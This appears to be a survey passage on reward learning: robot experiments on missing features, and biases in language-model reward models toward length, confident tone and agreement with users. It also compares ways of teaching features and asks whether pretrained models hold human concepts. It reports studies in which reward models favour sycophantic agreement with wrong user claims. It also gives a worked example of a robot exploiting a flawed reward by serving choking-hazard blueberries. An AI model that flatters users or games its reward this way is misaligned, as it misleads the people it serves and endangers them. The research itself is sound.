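Tien and colleagues tested the effect of a missing feature by hiding the position of the food from the feeding robot. A robot trained on a reward learned with the food visible succeeded 97.3 percent of the time. When the food was hidden, success fell to 4.0 percent, and the robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that couldn't see the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time. A robot can therefore feed someone without seeing the food, but it has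 to see the food to learn from comparisons that spilling it is bad. With the food visible, the learned reward gave 97 percent success here and 60 percent in the main comparison, so the exact figures may depend on details of the setup, but a fall to 4 percent is hard to explain without the missing feature.

A reward learner can receive all the inputs it needs to work out a concept and still fail to learn it. In the itch-scratching task, a good scratch touches the right spot, lands far enough from the previous contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs were enough to work this out, but learning failed even with more data, a larger network, error-free labels and no irrelevant inputs. The network performed much better when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. These networks were small and not pretrained, so a large pretrained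 model might not need the extra input.

Ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the robot behaved throughout. One model with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse behavior than another with 98.5 percent. Held-out pairs come from the same collection of movements as the training data, but a robot trained on the learned reward soon moves in ways that collection doesn't contain.

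### Length, confidence and agreement in language-model reward models

Nobody specifies the features a language-model reward model uses, so researchers look for them by changing an answer and checking how its score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, four of them recent and strong.

To test for length bias, researchers had a language model pad correct answers to school math problems from an average of 171 words to about 477. An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, was no better than chance at choosing between correct and incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it often preferred the padded correct answers to the incorrect ones. Several newer models were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers,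 and apparently overcorrected.

All five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer higher than the same answer preceded by an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

Fein and colleagues then added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model had got right without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Using only these questions was meant to ensure that the model already had the right answer, though a weak model could get some right by luck. A missing concept of correctness is therefore unlikely to explain the errors of the stronger models, which could recognize the correct answer but gave too much weight to agreeing with the user.

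The size of these effects varies. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a training dataset, checked its reward model's choices on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The model chose the longest answer for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concluded that length was not the main influence. Formatting may also have an influence, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that make text bold.

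### What the annotators preferred

A reward model that favors long answers may have accurately learned what its annotators liked. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the preference for length as spurious and suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats it as less clearly spurious, because people often want detail, which makes answers longer.

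Annotators seem to have only a limited preference for longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but that length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence alone. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A reward model trained mostly on moderate differences could learn that longer is always better. That would match the preferences in its training data, but the model would be wrong when one answer was much longer than the other, much as the feeding robot was wrong about how far to move the spoon.

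People may also use length to judge something they can't see directly, such as how informative an answer is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people who had first said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture those qualities. If a rater favors long answers only because she expects them to be more informative, she would prefer a short answer that told her just as much, and a reward model that learns to reward length for its own sake misrepresents her values. But some people care about length itself, and participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

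*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people prefer responses that agree with the user. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly each response validated the user, and checked the grader against human labels. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful response; in Chatbot Arena, real users voted; and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries judged responses.

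| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People mostly rewarded agreement when the user was right, which is reasonable. A reward model that can't distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement could learn from this to reward both, as the robot learned to avoid the laptop. Fein and colleagues found some evidence of this problem inside the reward models. They reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations. But removing a direction for agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or caused other problems. This suggests the two kinds of agreement overlap in the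 network, though a more complex method might still separate them.

The Chatbot Arena figure of +23.4 is different because those users apparently did like having their mistaken moral claims endorsed, so a reward model that learned this would reflect its data accurately. The table includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a figure based on so few could easily be off by ten points. Even so, the gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is large enough to suggest that the choice of annotators and instructions matters. The choice of examples matters too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant to 71 percent of comparisons in general arena data but only 20 percent in PRISM, a dataset about values, so PRISM gives a reward model much less evidence about formatting.

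### What would establish the cause

Fein and colleagues edited answers and scored them again, which showed that a reward model's score depends on the edit. The test doesn't reveal whether the model learned that dependence from annotators or from its original training on text, or whether it lacks a concept that would have prevented it. Correlations between score and length are weaker evidence of dependence, since better answers may also be longer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no amount of preference data alone can fully identify which features cause people's choices.

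Errors are easier to trace in a reward model with named features. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits such a model to preferences that Gemma, a language model, produced while following written principles that discourage sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because sycophancy was one of its features, the error probably came from Gemma's labels, although the weight could also reflect a correlation between sycophancy and some good quality that wasn't on the list. Leaving a feature out can also be useful, since the same paper found that a reward model is less able to learn a bias, such as gender discrimination, when its features lack the information the bias depends on.

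Experiments that change the training give the best causal evidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers, and the answers became shorter. But the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused these effects. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another trait, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because the difference may appear only in the new answers the trained model writes. None of the 30 published attempts to remove such biases that they examined reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

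To show that a reward model fails because it lacks a concept, researchers would have to supply the concept, change nothing else, and check whether the error disappears. Tien and colleagues did this with the food and the completed scratch, but none of these studies of language models did it for agreement or length. Researchers could test whether annotators value length itself by showing them the same content at two lengths and asking which they prefer.

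## Learning features first or together with the reward

If a robot has no feature for the distance between a coffee cup and its owner's body, the owner can fix this in two ways. She can teach it that feature separately and then show it how much the feature matters. Or she can give it many demonstrations or comparisons and have a neural network learn both the feature and its importance at once from raw measurements, such as the positions of the robot's joints. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from one group of roboticists who favor the first way, so it matters how much help they gave the competing methods.

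### A score for how well two representations agree

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) draw on a review of more than 100 papers to make the general case for teaching features explicitly. A person and a robot in the same kitchen receive different observations, o_H through her senses and o_R through its sensors. She condenses hers into a representation φ_H(o_H), and the robot condenses its own into φ_R(o_R), which might be a list of three distances. Her demonstrations depend on φ_H, but the robot interprets them as if they depended on φ_R. If φ_R lacks something φ_H contains, the robot may learn the wrong reward.

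The paper sets four requirements. The robot's representation should contain everything relevant to the task and as little else as possible, take little human effort to teach, and be open to inspection. The first three go into a score:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (size of φ_R)

F is a set of weights that turns the robot's features into an estimate of the person's features. The first term adds up the squared errors of the best possible weights over every sequence of states the two might observe. The second subtracts λ for each number in the robot's representation. F is limited to weighted sums as a stand-in for ease of teaching. A camera image may contain enough to work out the distance to her body, but no weighted sum of pixels gives that distance, so a robot would need a lot of data to extract it.

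Suppose the woman cares only about the distance from her body and the robot measures only the distance from her laptop, with both scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the best weight on the laptop distance is 0.8 and the average squared error is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If she moves the laptop to the far end of the table, the correlation might fall to 0, and the error with the best weight would rise to 1. A designer who checks only kitchens where the laptop sits beside its owner will think the robot's representation is much better than it is.

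Nobody can calculate ψ for a real person, because φ_H is in her head. Bobu and colleagues illustrate the score with robot tasks whose relevant features they already know, and say they offer no practical way to maximize it. The score also measures agreement with the person, even when she is wrong. Alice ignores which doors are unlocked, so representing that distinction would lower the score of a robot helping her, although the robot needs it to understand why she bought fast food. Bobu and colleagues recognize that a robot may know more than the person, and they list teaching her as an open problem.

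In their review, Bobu and colleagues argue for teaching features explicitly. Learning from raw observations takes enormous amounts of varied data, and features listed in advance leave things out. Features that a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by reconstructing images, may not correspond to anything people care about. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure always takes human effort. They recommend putting that effort into the representation first, because it is smaller than the task and can serve several tasks. Experiments can test this recommendation by comparing how much input each approach needs.

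### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposed a procedure, FERL, for a robot that discovers mid-task that it lacks a feature.

1. The robot carries a cup over a laptop and the person pushes its arm away. The robot estimates its situational confidence, and if that falls below a set threshold, it concludes that its features can't explain the push.

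2. It asks her for *feature traces*. She places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, here directly above the laptop, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights.

3. A small neural network learns to give each arm position a number. Within a trace, every earlier position should get a higher number than every later one, so a trace of 31 positions gives 465 ordered pairs. The network fits these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, using feature values where a reward model would use scores. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs. Another 90 pairs push the network to give all the starting points the same high value and all the end points the same low one.

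4. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. It compares the path it had planned with the path the push implies, and adjusts the new weight in proportion to how much the feature differs between them. Then it plans a new path.

Traces contain information that demonstrations lack. Someone who wants the cup kept away from the laptop will never demonstrate holding it over the keyboard, but her traces begin there. A demonstration also mixes what matters to her with how much it matters, because she has to trade off everything she cares about in a single movement.

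Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extended the method to robots that start with no features. A teacher who knew the algorithm taught six features to a real arm with seven joints. Four traces were enough for distance from the table and distance from the laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalized moving the cup over or between two objects, needed more traces and was still learned only roughly.

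Spurious correlations were a problem even here. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, so they trained each feature on one or the other. To learn a laptop feature that still worked after the laptop moved, the robot needed traces recorded with the laptop in several places.

### Comparing features first with demonstrations alone

The competing method was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (ME-IRL), which searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable under the Boltzmann formula. A neural network represented the reward and had to learn any missing features on its own. In the first set of tests, the robot already had one relevant feature, out of two, and one irrelevant feature. The ME-IRL network received the same two features.

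The researchers measured the error in the learned reward at 10,000 arm positions. They also planned 100 paths with each learned reward and scored the paths with the true reward. The last column of the table is the share of the variation that the choice of method explains, after allowing for other factors such as the task. It equals F divided by the sum of F and the second number in the brackets after F.

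| What people taught | What the researchers measured | Test result | Share explained by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing feature, taught by an expert | Error in the reward | F(1, 595) = 335.5 | 36% |
| One missing feature, taught by an expert | True reward of planned paths | F(1, 596) = 15.0 | 2.5% |
| One missing feature, taught by non-experts | Error in the reward | F(1, 62) = 41.2 | 40% |
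| All features, taught by an expert | Error in the reward | F(1, 535) = 148.8 | 22% |
| All features, taught by an expert (two harder tasks) | True reward of planned paths | F(1, 397) = 5.7 | 1.4% |
| All features, taught by non-experts | Error in the reward | No significant difference | |

FERL did better in every row with a test result. Its reward functions were much more accurate, but the paths the robot planned with them were only a little better. One likely reason is that a planner needs an accurate reward only along the routes it compares, while the reward error is measured everywhere the arm can reach. The advantage is small for someone who wants the cup carried safely today, but it matters more if the robot will later work in parts of the kitchen that nobody demonstrated.

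In the third row, p was below .0001. Twelve people taught the features, ten traces each, by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. ME-IRL had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, FERL learned how much each feature mattered from experts' corrections, so the non-experts taught only the features. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The 62 degrees of freedom match 36 rewards built from the volunteers' features plus 30 ME-IRL runs. The test treats these as independent, even though each volunteer contributed to three of the rewards. An effect this large would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

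The last row is the most important for robots that start without any features. When the reward depended entirely on features taught by non-experts, FERL no longer reliably beat ME-IRL. Bobu and colleagues suspect the simulator was the cause, and working in three dimensions with a mouse is certainly awkward. Errors in several features may also add up. The later review gives the same contrast in rougher numbers. Learning from well-taught features produced about a third of the error of learning from raw input, while learning from noisy features produced about as much error as raw input.

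Given enough demonstrations, ME-IRL also recovered a true reward that depended only on distance from the table, and its paths were as good as FERL's.

### Asking which behaviors are alike

Feature traces require a person to know which feature she is teaching. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (*SIRL*, 2023) tried to learn people's features without asking them to name any. They showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. A person may judge two movements similar even if they look different, because both keep a cup low and away from a laptop.

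A network turns each movement into a short list of numbers. For movements A and P that she judged alike, and N that she left out, training reduces

max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. The loss reaches zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least α. A second network then learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, with the lists as its input. People who want opposite things can share the first network, since one may want the cup low and another high.

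In simulation, the researchers compared the similarity method with networks that learned their features from preference comparisons, made either by one simulated person or by groups of 10 or 50. All the methods got the same number of answers for learning features. In the harder of the two simulated worlds, each movement of a robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers, and the simulated people cared about four features. With 1,000 answers, the similarity method predicted those features best and learned 20 new reward functions most accurately. With 100 answers, it was no better than chance at learning rewards in the arm world.

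Networks that had learned their features from preferences were often worse at learning a new reward than a network with random, untrained weights. According to Bobu and colleagues, the preference-trained networks may have done worse because they had picked up features that merely correlated with the training choices. This result is the clearest evidence here against learning features and reward together, because those networks had received just as much human input. It only concerns reusing features for a new reward, and doesn't show that they worked badly for the original one.

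Ten people from the campus community then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm. The resulting representation was about twice as good as a random network at predicting the two features (p < .0001). It also improved predictions of which movements participants preferred (p = .025), including for people whose own similarity answers the researchers had left out (p = .043). The last two results are modest, as expected with ten people. The researchers had also explained both features beforehand, and they say they had almost "engineered" what participants paid attention to.

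Some participants also found it hard to trade off the two features. If movement A matches B in height and C in distance from the laptop, participants have to decide which feature counts for more to say which pair is more alike. Similarity answers therefore carry some information about preferences, though the method treats them as neutral.

### Features from camera images

Most of these robots received exact positions, but Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, used video. They started with a network already trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last layer, which produces 32 numbers per image, using 150 sets of three videos ranked by a simulated person. Their method, RAPL, compares two videos by pairing up their frames so that the total difference between paired frames is as small as possible. The robot's reward is how closely its video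 matches videos of expert demonstrations.

In the main test, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. Robots trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 70 percent of the time, roughly as often as robots trained with the true reward. None of the alternatives got much above 10 percent. With only 25 ranked sets, RAPL still reached about 45 percent. The main alternative predicted the reward directly from images, as a language-model reward model does from text. It improved with 300 sets but still did much worse than RAPL, and its network focused on irrelevant parts of the picture.

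RAPL's rewards also transferred between robots. The researchers learned a reward from videos of one make of arm and used it to train another, which again succeeded about as often as it did with the true reward. In a simpler two-dimensional world, a larger pusher trained with a reward learned from videos of a small one succeeded about 80 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the small pusher itself. The larger pusher is better suited to the task, and the reward evidently captured the goal well enough for the pusher to use that advantage.

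RAPL only partly belongs with the feature-first methods. The simulated person ranked videos by how much reward they earned, so RAPL learns its features from preferences, as a network does when it learns features and reward together. But it uses the comparisons only to learn the representation, and uses demonstrations to define the goal. Its success suggests that preference data can teach good features if the learner doesn't also have to extract the whole reward from that data.

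These results are weaker evidence about pretrained networks than they seem. Tian and colleagues also built rewards from several pretrained image encoders without any human feedback. In the pushing task, the rank correlation of those rewards with the true reward was between −0.10 and 0.03, compared with 0.59 for RAPL and 0.38 for direct prediction. One of the encoders reached 0.19 after further training on images from the task. The encoders may still have contained the right features, because a plain distance between images counts every difference, including color differences that the person ignores. The direct method also started from a pretrained network and still failed with 150 sets. So the advantage of learning features first remained after pretraining, at least with a network that is small by current standards and a simulated person. A larger model whose features already match what people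 care about might need only a few comparisons to weight them, and teaching features separately would then add little.

### How equal was the human input?

| Comparison | Features first | Competing method |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, one missing feature | 10 traces (about 310 arm positions) and corrections | 10 demonstrations (about 610 positions) |
| FERL, three features from nothing | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 positions) | 30 demonstrations (about 1,920 positions) |
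| SIRL, simulated people | Up to 1,000 similarity answers, then comparisons for each new reward | The same number of comparisons about other rewards, then the same comparisons |
| SIRL, real people | 1,000 similarity answers in total, then 70 comparisons per person | 70 comparisons per person |
| RAPL against direct prediction | 150 ranked sets and 10 expert demonstrations | 150 ranked sets |

FERL did better than ME-IRL with fewer recorded positions, which counts in its favor, but positions are a poor measure of effort. Dragging an arm away from a laptop may be easier or harder than demonstrating a whole task. The study of SIRL with real people was an unequal comparison, because SIRL had 1,000 similarity answers and the random network had none. It shows that those answers contained useful information, but the same people might have done as well by answering 100 more questions about their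 preferences. RAPL also had ten demonstrations that the direct method did not have.

The simulated SIRL comparison was the fairest, but none of the competing methods used the entire budget of answers to learn the single reward the robot needed. That option matters to someone with one robot and one task.

### What a value word means and how much it counts

The two-stage approach also applies to values that people have words for. A woman using a walking-route app can take a dark canal path, which takes 12 minutes and crosses no roads, or lit streets, which take 18 minutes and have four crossings. She takes the streets. If the app measures safety by counting crossings, the canal path counts as both faster and safer, so the app may infer that she cares about neither speed nor safety. If it measures safety by lighting, it infers that she gave up six minutes to be safe.

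The second app is right if she chose the streets for their lighting. The first has the wrong meaning for "safe", so it can't learn her *value system*, meaning how she ranks safety against speed. The app could ask which route is safer before asking which one she would take. People may agree more about the first question than the second, in which case many users could share the answers to it. But if this woman fears traffic more than the dark, the shared meaning will be wrong for her, however carefully the app learns her ranking.

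### The case for learning both at once

When features and reward are learned together, the person only has to give the demonstrations or comparisons she would have given anyway. Some things she cares about may also be hard to teach separately. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which people may not know how to express in a feature trace. They add that a strict limit, such as a line the arm must never cross, would be cumbersome to teach by moving gradually from high to low.

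Learning both the features and the reward from preferences also trains the network to find features that affect people's choices. When people instead judge which movements look alike, they may be responding to differences in style that would never affect their choices.

The best argument in principle for learning features together with the reward is that it preserves uncertainty about the features. Suppose every trace started above a laptop with a stack of papers beside it, and the traces make it 60 percent probable that the feature is distance from the laptop and 40 percent that it is distance from the papers. A learner that settles its features first keeps the laptop and discards the papers. Then the person chooses a path that passes close to the laptop and far from the papers, which she would do 90 percent of the time if the papers mattered and 10 percent of the time if the laptop did.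 A learner that kept both possibilities raises the probability of the papers to 86 percent. The learner that discarded the papers can only treat her choice as a mistake or as a preference for having coffee near the laptop.

None of the methods compared here uses this advantage. FERL and SIRL each train a single feature network, and the ME-IRL network also produces only one answer. Carrying uncertainty forward was easy for the learner that considered two construals, but it is much harder with millions of network weights. When Reddy and colleagues estimated a player's beliefs and rewards together, they did worse than when they first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Letting later data revise the features doesn't always help either. In the SIRL experiments, the representation learned from similarity worked best when the researchers froze it before learning rewards, while all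 the others worked better if they could still change.

### When to use each order

Teaching features first makes most sense when the robot lacks one feature, the person knows what it is, and she can move the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. It is also more useful when many tasks or people will use the same features. If 1,000 similarity answers save each later user 50 comparisons, the effort is recovered after 20 users, so a single user would do better to skip it. Teaching features first also helps more if the robot will work in situations its training data don't cover, because features that were correlated in training may not be correlated there.

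Learning the features and reward together is the better choice for one simple reward in familiar conditions, as ME-IRL's success with distance from the table suggests. It also suits cases where nobody can say which features matter, provided that the demonstrations vary enough to separate the likely candidates. If they don't, adding a few traces or similarity questions about the ambiguous feature would take little effort. If novices would have to teach every feature through a clumsy interface, the evidence doesn't suggest that teaching the features first would produce a better reward, so developers may as well choose whichever kind of teaching people find easier.

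## Whether pretrained models already have the concepts that reward learning needs

People can use traces, similarity questions and long runs of demonstrations to give a robot features it lacks. A large language model starts with far more features because its developers *pretrain* it, meaning that they first train it to predict enormous amounts of text. A *multimodal* model also learns from images. If pretraining gives the model a concept of hot coffee, and of people not wanting it near them, the woman in the kitchen may only need to teach it which of its concepts she cares about.

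### The optimistic argument

1. People write about and photograph what matters to them, and they do so using their own distinctions.
2. A model that predicts this material well has to pick up those distinctions. One that can't tell a joke from an insult will often be wrong about the next line of a conversation.
3. Reward learning then doesn't have to build concepts. It only has to select the ones the reward depends on and weight them.
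4. Selecting an existing concept takes far less evidence than building a new one.
5. Concept mismatch therefore shrinks to the problem of pointing at the right concept.

A rough calculation supports the fourth step. Suppose a model has a million concepts and a person's choices depend on exactly one of them. A well-chosen comparison splits the remaining candidates in half, so 20 comparisons are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, about 38 are needed. By contrast, 100 similarity answers were too few to give the simulated robot arm useful features.

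Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, is also a leading source of optimism about it. Under his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world favors certain concepts, so very different minds will converge on them. In a box of gas, for example, almost nothing about a single molecule makes a difference across the room, but temperature and pressure do. Any predictor with limited memory, whether a person, a neural network or an alien, does well to track those and forget the rest. The AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers this idea of information at a distance and its bearing on learning human values. It also discusses unnatural abstractions in humans, which would be exceptions to the hypothesis.

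Some exceptions may not matter, because a model can learn a concept from language even if observing the physical world doesn't inevitably lead to it. An alien studying plates probably wouldn't discover the kosher rule that separates meat plates from dairy plates, but people have written about that rule for centuries. In its strongest form, the optimistic argument has two independent supports, since models can learn concepts such as "tree" from physical regularities and concepts such as "kosher" from human text.

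Neither support shows how much people care about each thing. "Tree" and "pain" could both be natural concepts without any natural rate of exchange between them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth himself gave only about a 10 percent chance that AI ends up aligned simply by continuing on its current path. He added that one could argue this was more likely to work than many deliberate proposals, including variants of inverse reinforcement learning.

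### Four conditions

Four separate conditions must be met for a trained system to act on a human concept. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Suppose a robot that prepares snacks for toddlers needs the concept "choking hazard", and parents teach it by comparing photographs of plates.

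The model has to represent the concept, which means something inside it must distinguish whole grapes, coins and marbles from purée and sliced banana. Researchers could check this by trying to predict from the model's internal activity which items are dangerous.

A model also has to apply the concept correctly to new cases. It might repeat the standard advice about grapes and then suggest cutting a sausage into thick rounds, which can block a toddler's throat just as a grape can.

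The learned reward has to depend on the concept. Developers could start with a model that recognizes sausage as a choking hazard and still train a reward model that ignores choking. If every dangerous plate in the parents' comparisons was also untidy, a reward model that scored only tidiness would fit their choices perfectly. To test for this, someone could photograph the same plate with the grapes whole and then quartered, and see whether the score changes.

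Finally, the reward has to depend on the right concept strongly enough to guide a robot that is trained to maximize it. Suppose the reward is 10 points for a plate with no choking hazard, plus 1 point for each piece of fruit. The parents never saw a plate with more than eight pieces, so a safe plate always scored higher than a dangerous one. The robot has time either to cut up five pieces of fruit or to tip out thirty whole blueberries, which are a choking hazard. The safe plate earns 15 points and the blueberries earn 30, so the robot serves the blueberries. It does so even though the reward depends on the right concept, as any test on plates like the parents' would have confirmed.

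### Sorting objects as people do

The richest evidence is about whether models represent human concepts. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a task from psychology in which a participant sees three objects and picks the odd one out. Participants aren't told what to judge by, so their choices reveal which features they rely on. The researchers already had 4.7 million human judgments about 1,854 everyday objects. They gave the same task to GPT-3.5, which read each object's name and description, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures.

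They used each set of judgments to compute 66 numbers, or dimensions, for every object. Objects that a participant tended to pair got similar numbers.

| | People | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from the dimensions (chance is 33%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories (chance is about 10%) | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
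| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |

The first row shows that the models judged by stable criteria, but it doesn't measure agreement with people, because the researchers predicted each system's choices from its own other choices. The second row shows that familiar categories such as animals and food emerged without anyone asking for them. The third row is the most direct test of agreement, but its standard is lenient, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variation.

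People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, but GPT-3.5 had none for color or shape. In one case, people chose by redness while the model chose by whether an object was protective. If a value learner used GPT-3.5's dimensions to interpret a woman who always reaches for the red mug, it would have to attribute her choice to some preference other than color. Gemini did better on shape but had no dimension for red or black.

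*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a task in which models inferred concepts from context. Although the models had learned only from text, their representations predicted people's judgments and resembled patterns of human brain activity.

Du and colleagues' two main models date from 2023 or earlier. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that larger models ought to be able to do whatever smaller ones can and, if anything, tend to generalize better. On that view, a success in an old model is decent evidence about new ones, though a failure may be out of date. For example, a model that sees images is less likely than GPT-3.5 to miss colors.

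### Where the resemblance weakens

The gap extends beyond color. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models matched people well on aspects such as emotion but poorly on what people sense or do with their bodies. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), apparently an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images.

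In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal representations of words instead of asking the models questions. They digitized three studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. A dress, for example, is a more typical item of clothing than a bandage. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and for each of more than 40 open models, the researchers grouped words with similar lists.

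They compared these groups with the human categories using a score that is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.45 at their input layer and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The models did much worse at judging how typical an item is of its category. The rank correlation between people's ratings and an item's closeness to its category inside a model, such as "dress" to "clothing", was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. A robot asked to wash the clothing must distinguish a dress, which belongs in the machine, from a bandage, which probably doesn't.

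This is weaker evidence of missing concepts than it first appears. The main typicality test used the input layer, a lookup table that a model consults before it processes anything. Distances inside a model can also understate how well its answers match people's. Du and colleagues found that the judgments of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, correlated with people's at 0.70, while distances between its internal features correlated at only 0.42. (They took those features from its vision component alone. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.)

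Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Their efficiency score favors groups whose members lie close together, and they formed the models' groups with a procedure that minimizes that spread, so human categories had little chance of scoring better. The study excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to model internals.

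In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including recent frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. They then sorted the answers into kinds. For "art", a person might mention a colorful painting or a feeling of awe. All the models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states.

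For each word, the researchers compared each model's mix of answers with people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

When the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, morality and touch, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. The researchers also found features inside Gemma, an open model, that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening a feature made the model mention more properties of that kind. So the models seem to have the concepts but don't use them when people would.

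The comparison with people somewhat overstates the gap in the listing task, because the ceiling of 0.97 measures how well two groups agree on average, and a single person would match the group less closely. The first experiment also compared German speakers' answers with answers in English, which may have widened the gap, though the second experiment produced nearly the same one. Neither the averaging nor the language difference is likely to explain a fall from above 0.9 to below 0.4.

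Listing is probably the more relevant task for reward learning. A reward model receives two answers to a request, with no instruction to consider how each would feel to read. Even if emotional tone matters to the person and the model would rate it accurately when prompted, that knowledge may have little effect on the score.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow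 it, and then correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. Rane and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that machines should face a higher standard of proof than people, since people can assume more about one another's grasp of a shared word.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The models' average failure rates on the concepts they had defined correctly were 0.55 for recognizing examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

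The researchers doubled the error rate for recognition so that a value of 1 would mean guessing. The models actually got about 28 percent of those questions wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical forum post, objects to the doubling and points out that the study has no human baseline. Both complaints are reasonable, and students also memorize definitions they can't use. But the post also halves the other two rates, to 20 percent each, while the paper describes doubling only the recognition scores. According to the paper, the models failed 40 percent of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

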